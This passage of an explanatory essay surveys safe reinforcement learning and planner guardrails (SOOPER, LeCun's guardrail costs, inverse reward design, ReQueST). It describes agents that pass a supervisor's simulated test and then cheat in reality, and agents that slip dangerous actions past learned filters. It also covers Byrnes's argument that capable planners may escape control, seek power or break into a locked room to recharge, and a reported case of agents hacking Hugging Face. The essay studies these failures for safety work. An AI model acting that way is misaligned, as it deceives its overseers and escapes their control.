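A robot that can safely collect real data can correct such an error. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, a method that starts with a safe but slow policy, the *prior*. The agent tries its own actions on the real machine and hands control to the prior before it can exceed its safety budget.

At each step t, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what would follow if the agent took the proposed action and then switched to the prior. The agent may take the action only if

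cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic forecast < d

Leaving out discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. An action forecast to use 5 would bring the total to 9, so the filter allows it. One forecast to use 7 would bring the total to 11, so the prior takes over. The forecast comes from a learned world model, with an extra amount added where the model is uncertain. This amount shrinks as the agent collects data, so the agent can do more without triggering the prior.

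Between real episodes, the agent also trains inside the world model, where it can try dangerous actions freely. An imagined episode ends when the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the prior would go on to earn. This gives the agent an incentive to find plans that do better than the prior without triggering a takeover.

Wendl and colleagues trained a small race car in this way on real hardware, with 60 control decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended up with roughly twice the prior's reward, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

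Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps to its budget with high probability in every episode. The proof assumes that the prior is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates, which in practice come from an ensemble, are reliable. The budget again applies to expected cost, and they leave limits on particular states to future work.

### What agents learn from being overridden

SOOPER's agent learns to avoid triggering the prior. DMPS has a similar effect because it records a large negative reward for each action that the shield rejects. Without such measures, whether an agent learns to account for overrides depends on its learning algorithm.

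Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed this for several standard algorithms. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if a supervisor would block it. They prove that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, once it has tried every action in every state often enough.

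*Sarsa* instead bases its estimates on the next action. If that is the action the agent's policy chose, Sarsa ignores overrides too. If it is the action that was carried out, the agent allows for future overrides but not for one at the current step. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, so they take overrides fully into account.

The researchers illustrated the difference with an agent that can do a task in simulation or in reality and can cheat in either. A supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and, if the agent cheats in the simulation, stops it from working in reality.

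| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with intended actions | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat and is stopped | −3 |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

An honest agent would have earned a reward of 2. The evolution strategy earned the most by passing the supervisor's test and then cheating. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

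Because of this indifference, a car trained by Q-learning may keep driving at the wall and rely on the filter to stop it, which becomes dangerous if someone removes the filter after training. An agent that learns to avoid overrides needs the filter less, but it can avoid them either by staying away from danger or by finding dangerous actions that the filter does not detect. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent found ways to get dangerous actions past a learned filter.

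### Harms that nobody has listed

Suppose the household robot has a perfect filter against collisions and dropped objects. The robot can still shove the mug under the sofa, because the mug hits nothing and doesn't break. It can repeat this loop all day without entering a state the designers listed as unsafe. They could add "mug under the sofa" to the list, but the robot might then push the mug behind the curtain.

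Some harms also depend on things the model leaves out. Repeated forceful grasps eventually broke a finger on the LEAP Hand. A filter could have limited the force of each grasp, but it could not have limited accumulated wear unless its model of the hand included wear.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending filters to conversations with AI systems. In its example, a filter would change an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter would need to predict what the person will do with the advice, and somebody would have to define the harmful outcomes in advance. That is possible for a bowl in a microwave, but much harder for advice that leads someone into a bad investment or a quarrel with a friend.

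## Guardrail costs inside the planner, and the states their designers did not foresee

A safety filter checks actions that a planner has already chosen. The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun wants planners to take danger into account while they are choosing. In his design, the planner adds fixed costs for dangerous states to the cost of the task when it compares plans.

### One total for the task and its dangers

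LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes a system that starts by turning sensor readings into a representation of the current state. A world model then predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. A *task cost* measures how far the final state is from the goal, and *guardrail costs* measure the danger in every predicted state along the way. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the actions that minimise

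C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

where C is the task cost, G is the sum of the guardrail costs, and s₁ to s_T are the predicted states.

This is model predictive control, the family of methods that includes MPPI. If the future is uncertain, the world model can predict several outcomes, and the planner can minimise either the average cost or the highest. For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels, with guardrail costs at each. For example, a trip from New York to Paris includes getting to the airport, which includes finding a taxi.

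The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes one of LeCun's examples of a guardrail, a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a household robot has to clear a knife off a table where someone is sitting. The task cost is the number of seconds this takes, or 20 if the knife stays on the table.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
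|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the knife past the person into a drawer | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Tuck the arm in and drive around to the drawer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the knife on the table | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot drives around. Without the guardrail it would have swung the knife.

The guardrail only adds a cost to this sum, so the robot would still have swung the knife if both safe plans had cost 60. In a 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wrote that AI systems should be able to act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". Taken literally, this more recent wording would make guardrails a hard limit instead, like the one a safety filter imposes.

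### Why LeCun prefers this to fine-tuning

Developers make language models safer mainly by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples or ratings of good behaviour. In a 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called instead for systems that are "controllable and safe by design".

One argument for this concerns how language models write. They produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

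(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. LeCun concluded in 2024 that such models can't be made factual or non-toxic without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but models can notice and correct mistakes. LeCun's position also seems to have softened. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun told journalists in Seoul in October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. LeCun also said that current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. One error can ruin a long answer in those fields, so success there is evidence against the formula.

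A better argument is that the planner applies its guardrails to each new situation. It predicts what would happen and calculates the danger before acting, whereas a fine-tuned policy may behave badly in a situation unlike its training examples. The planner's designers can also add a guardrail without retraining the world model.

The planner also produces an explicit plan. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) points out that people could check this plan for catastrophic states before the system carries it out, if they can interpret the world model's representation. The essay also notes that LeCun leaves the guardrail costs unspecified.

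### From the lecture to working systems

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company is developing world models with LeCun's *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA model predicts an abstract summary of the next state and leaves out details such as exact pixel values. LeCun described such models in an April lecture as crucial for systems that take safe and meaningful actions (Brown University, 2026).

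Researchers have already used a planner with a learned world model to control robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, trained a world model on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects. The planner minimised the difference between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. These experiments tested the world model and the task cost but not the guardrails, because the planner's objective had no separate cost for danger.

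*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave language-model agents guardrails that used a world model's predictions. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Constraining the agent with predictions could give useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agent sometimes completed fewer tasks. These agents don't use LeCun's design, but his planner would also depend on predictions of danger.

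In JEPA, even a fixed rule against hitting people depends on a learned component to find people in the abstract summary. If the summary leaves out a glass door, no guardrail can penalise driving into it. If the world model keeps learning, its summaries may change while the guardrail that uses them stays the same.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, raised the best-known objection to this design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In the 2022 paper named in that title, LeCun calls the fixed costs the *intrinsic cost*, compares them to pain and hunger, and suggests adding others for curiosity and for empathy with people. A separate trained part, the *critic*, estimates the future intrinsic cost.

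Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable planner kind or controllable. The paper only sketches the empathy cost, so Byrnes guesses how engineers might build it. People would label video frames by, for example, whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether those humans are happy, and whether they are praising it. Engineers would train a network to predict the labels, freeze it, and put it in the planner.

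This network could fail even if it learned the labels perfectly, because the labels omit most of what people care about. In Byrnes's example, an AI straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and they praise it deliriously. The scene gets the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and shows no pain.

The same problem can affect much simpler guardrails. Suppose the robot with the knife could put it on a low stool next to a toddler in 3 seconds, without swinging its arm. This plan has a total cost of 3, so the planner would choose it over driving around to the drawer. The designers could add a rule about stools, but only if they foresaw this case.

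The learned parts can also make mistakes. The frozen network can misjudge scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic can misjudge plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes argues that the planner's search makes both problems worse, and imagines an AI that, while editing films of happy people, finds a strange texture that the network rates far above any real scene.

A commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's summaries as input instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network more reliable, but said people would find it harder to label summaries they can't interpret. A penalty for unfamiliar plans might help, but Byrnes warned that the obvious versions would stop the AI from learning new things or doing research.

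LeCun (2022) says the costs must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But if the network contains a high-reward pocket, freezing it also preserves the pocket.

### What the experiments support

Good evidence supports the part of the objection about search. The boat in *CoastRunners*, the first *Doom* controllers and Bakshi and Bose's planner all exploited errors in a reward or a world model. Bakshi and Bose's planner is the closest of these to LeCun's design because it used a form of model predictive control.

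Byrnes also predicts that a very capable planner of this kind would try to escape human control, gather power and deceive people. In July 2026 Byrnes restated the warning for any artificial general intelligence that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or search. Byrnes argues that control over one's situation helps with almost any goal. Suppose a robot has a "hunger" cost of 100 for a flat battery, and its world model predicts that people will recharge it 95% of the time, so waiting for them has an expected cost of 5. If breaking into a locked room with a charger has a cost of only 1, the planner will choose to break in.

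The reasoning is valid for a planner with these numbers, but only if the planner has a long enough horizon, an accurate model of what people will do, and no guardrail that covers the locked room. The planners in the experiments above looked ahead a few seconds and had no model of people. Their failures show that search finds errors in a cost function, but not how often those errors would lead a more capable planner to seek power, or whether its designers would notice in time. Byrnes thinks the problem is probably solvable, since humans are sometimes kind, but says nobody has solved it yet.

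### LeCun's comparison with aircraft

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with cars and aircraft. In a reply quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), he compares worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI with worrying in 1920 about turbojet safety. He says mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. 박 reports that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, and that progress is too gradual for an AI to take over suddenly.

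Much of the evidence so far fits this view. When researchers noticed agents running away in hide-and-seek, they added a boundary, and engineers improved a robot arm's throws by measuring its motors. These repairs were possible because the failures were visible and did little damage, and because the agent could not interfere with the repair. People disagree mostly about whether these conditions will continue to hold. Byrnes doubts that a test case would be enough to fix a planner that finds errors in its own costs, because a patch for one error leaves the others. Unlike a jet engine, such a planner searches for the conditions its designers failed to test.

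In 2023 LeCun also said that detailed discussion was premature until somebody had a semi-credible design. That was fair when the design was only a sketch, but the argument is weaker now that AMI Labs is building the world models.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about a case in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed people for such incidents, which he called "totally preventable", and said the agents had done what people asked in badly designed sandboxes. Better sandboxes would help, but the boat in the lagoon also did what it was asked in a way nobody wanted, and a planner with guardrail costs could fail in the same way.

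### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

Alex Turner gives a different reply to fears about reward maximisers in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward does not automatically become a trained agent's goal, but strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but training has never strengthened a habit of pressing it, so the robot has no particular reason to seize the button.

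In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a world model. Turner had already written in the essay that its main lessons probably apply more widely, though the setup would affect what an agent comes to value. Turner also calls AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward, "explicitly a reward-maximizer".

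The argument doesn't rule out high-reward pockets, even for policy-gradient agents. An agent can circle in a lagoon without any concept of a score, because hitting the targets earned points and training made the circling more likely. Turner's point is about what such an agent would do in a new situation, where it might, for example, keep looking for targets to hit instead of tampering with the scoreboard.

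A planner is different because its designers program it to predict the cost of each plan and act on the plan with the lowest cost. It doesn't have to learn to minimise cost, so Turner's main argument doesn't apply to it.

One of Turner's conclusions may still hold for some planners. Suppose the household robot considers rewiring its own cost module to always read zero. If the planner applies its present cost to the predicted room, this plan scores badly because the room is still untidy. If it instead adds up the module's predicted future readings, rewiring looks ideal. LeCun's diagrams apply the costs to predicted states, as in the safer version. Such a planner would have little reason to tamper with its cost module, but it would still exploit any mistake in its existing cost.

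### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers can't list every danger in advance, the planner could allow for dangers they missed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their planner treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

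In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. The designer writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later works somewhere with lava, which the reward doesn't mention. An ordinary planner treats lava as harmless and routes the robot through it.

Let w̃ be the written reward and w a possible true reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

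P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × true return, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with 10 cells of dirt and one with 6 cells of grass. Crossing a cell of dirt loses the robot 1 point. The planner initially assigns a 50% probability that the true penalty for each cell of grass is 1 point, and a 50% probability that it is 3. The designer had to choose between two rewards, and picked the one that sends the robot along the dirt.

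If grass truly costs 3, the dirt route is 8 points better, and with β = 0.5 a designer would pick this reward 98% of the time. If grass costs 1, the dirt route is 4 points worse, and a designer would pick it only 12% of the time. The probability that grass costs 3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

The written reward gives no such evidence about lava. The training map had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whatever lava's true value. The planner's uncertainty about lava therefore does not change.

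Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points. The robot can now cross 6 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, or take a detour over 14 cells of dirt. The planner considers three equally likely values for a cell of lava.

| True value of a lava cell | Return through the lava | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 6 |
| 0 | 14 | 6 |
| +10 | 34 | 6 |
| Average | 14 | 6 |
| Worst case | −6 | 6 |

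A planner that maximised the average return across possible true rewards would still drive through the lava, because it assigns equal probability to lava being good and bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the planner *risk-averse*. It samples possible true rewards and picks the plan with the best worst-case return, which in this example is the detour.

In their simulated tests, this planner entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward. They also tried a harder version in which the robot received numerical readings instead of terrain labels, and a test of reward hacking in which two measurements agreed in training but later disagreed. The risk-averse planner helped there too, because the written reward could not show which measurement the designer cared about.

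### What the lava robot has to know

The robot needs a measurement that distinguishes lava from dirt. If its sensors give the same reading for both, it has no basis for avoiding the lava. The possible rewards it considers must also include one close to the true reward, and it needs information about which environments the designer had in mind.

The method can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. A new footbridge is as unfamiliar as lava, so the robot might avoid the footbridge too. In a cluttered house, almost every scene contains something new, and a planner that plans for the worst value of each new thing may do nothing useful.

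The method also relies on the written reward producing good behaviour in training. Suppose the designer of the household robot approved the camera reward without noticing that it led the robot to shove mugs under the sofa. The method would treat this behaviour as evidence that the designer wanted mugs there. It may therefore reinforce mistakes the designer overlooked, even though it protects against situations the designer never encountered.

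*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) later tested the same idea with people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combined these as evidence about one true reward. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this was faster than writing a single reward for all the environments and gave better results. The studies support treating written rewards as evidence, but they don't test whether a robot would avoid a danger that none of the environments contained.

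### Judging plans before anyone acts on them

People can often recognise a danger on sight even if they hadn't thought to write it down. Bakshi and Bose used this when they labelled their planner's behaviour, but the planner had to act before they could label what it did. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes *ReQueST* (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a DeepMind method that shows people imagined behaviour instead.

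ReQueST starts with a world model trained on random movements or safe demonstrations. An optimiser searches in this model for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which an ensemble of scorers disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may lie in a high-reward pocket
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which may be unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already seen

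The person gives a reward for each step of the imagined behaviour, and the scorers learn from these labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied. A planner uses model predictive control to act on the learned reward only after that.

If the scorer overrates any room with the robot parked in the corner, a search for high predicted reward would soon produce an imagined clip of the robot in the corner of an untidy room. A person would give the clip a low rating, and that rating would correct the scorer before a planner could exploit the error with a real robot in a living room.

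Leike and Reddy report tests on two simulated tasks in which a program stood in for the human user. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Agents that learned only from their own behaviour went straight to the goal during training, so they never learned about the trap. ReQueST generated hypothetical states in and around the trap.

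| Result in the navigation test | ReQueST, with enough queries | Methods adapted from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that crash | about 0 | about 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Share of runs that reach the goal | about 0.6 to 0.8 | much lower |

With few queries, ReQueST also crashed about 90% of the time, so its safety depended on the person labelling enough imagined behaviour. Even with plenty of labels, a fifth or more of its runs avoided the trap but did not reach the goal.

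The other task was a video game in which a car has to cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass. ReQueST, working from images, reached a best reward of nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. The most useful of the four kinds of behaviour depended on the task and on how much data the scorers already had. The most informative clips could be unrealistic, so the researchers had to balance realism against information.

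### Faults that a person would approve

ReQueST corrects the scorer but not the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a thrown mug will land safely on the shelf, the person sees a tidy room and rates the clip highly. The scorer is then right about the imagined room, but the robot breaks the mug when it carries out the plan. World models trained only on safe demonstrations are especially prone to such errors. A clip also wouldn't reveal the slow wear that broke the LEAP Hand's finger.

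The search during labelling also needs to be at least as thorough as the search afterwards. Otherwise a planner that compares new plans at every step could find a pocket that the labelling missed.

Leike and Reddy named three-dimensional environments with more realistic physics as a next step. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a simulated three-dimensional world seen from the agent's viewpoint. Human contractors provided all the data, including the safe demonstrations for the world model. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.
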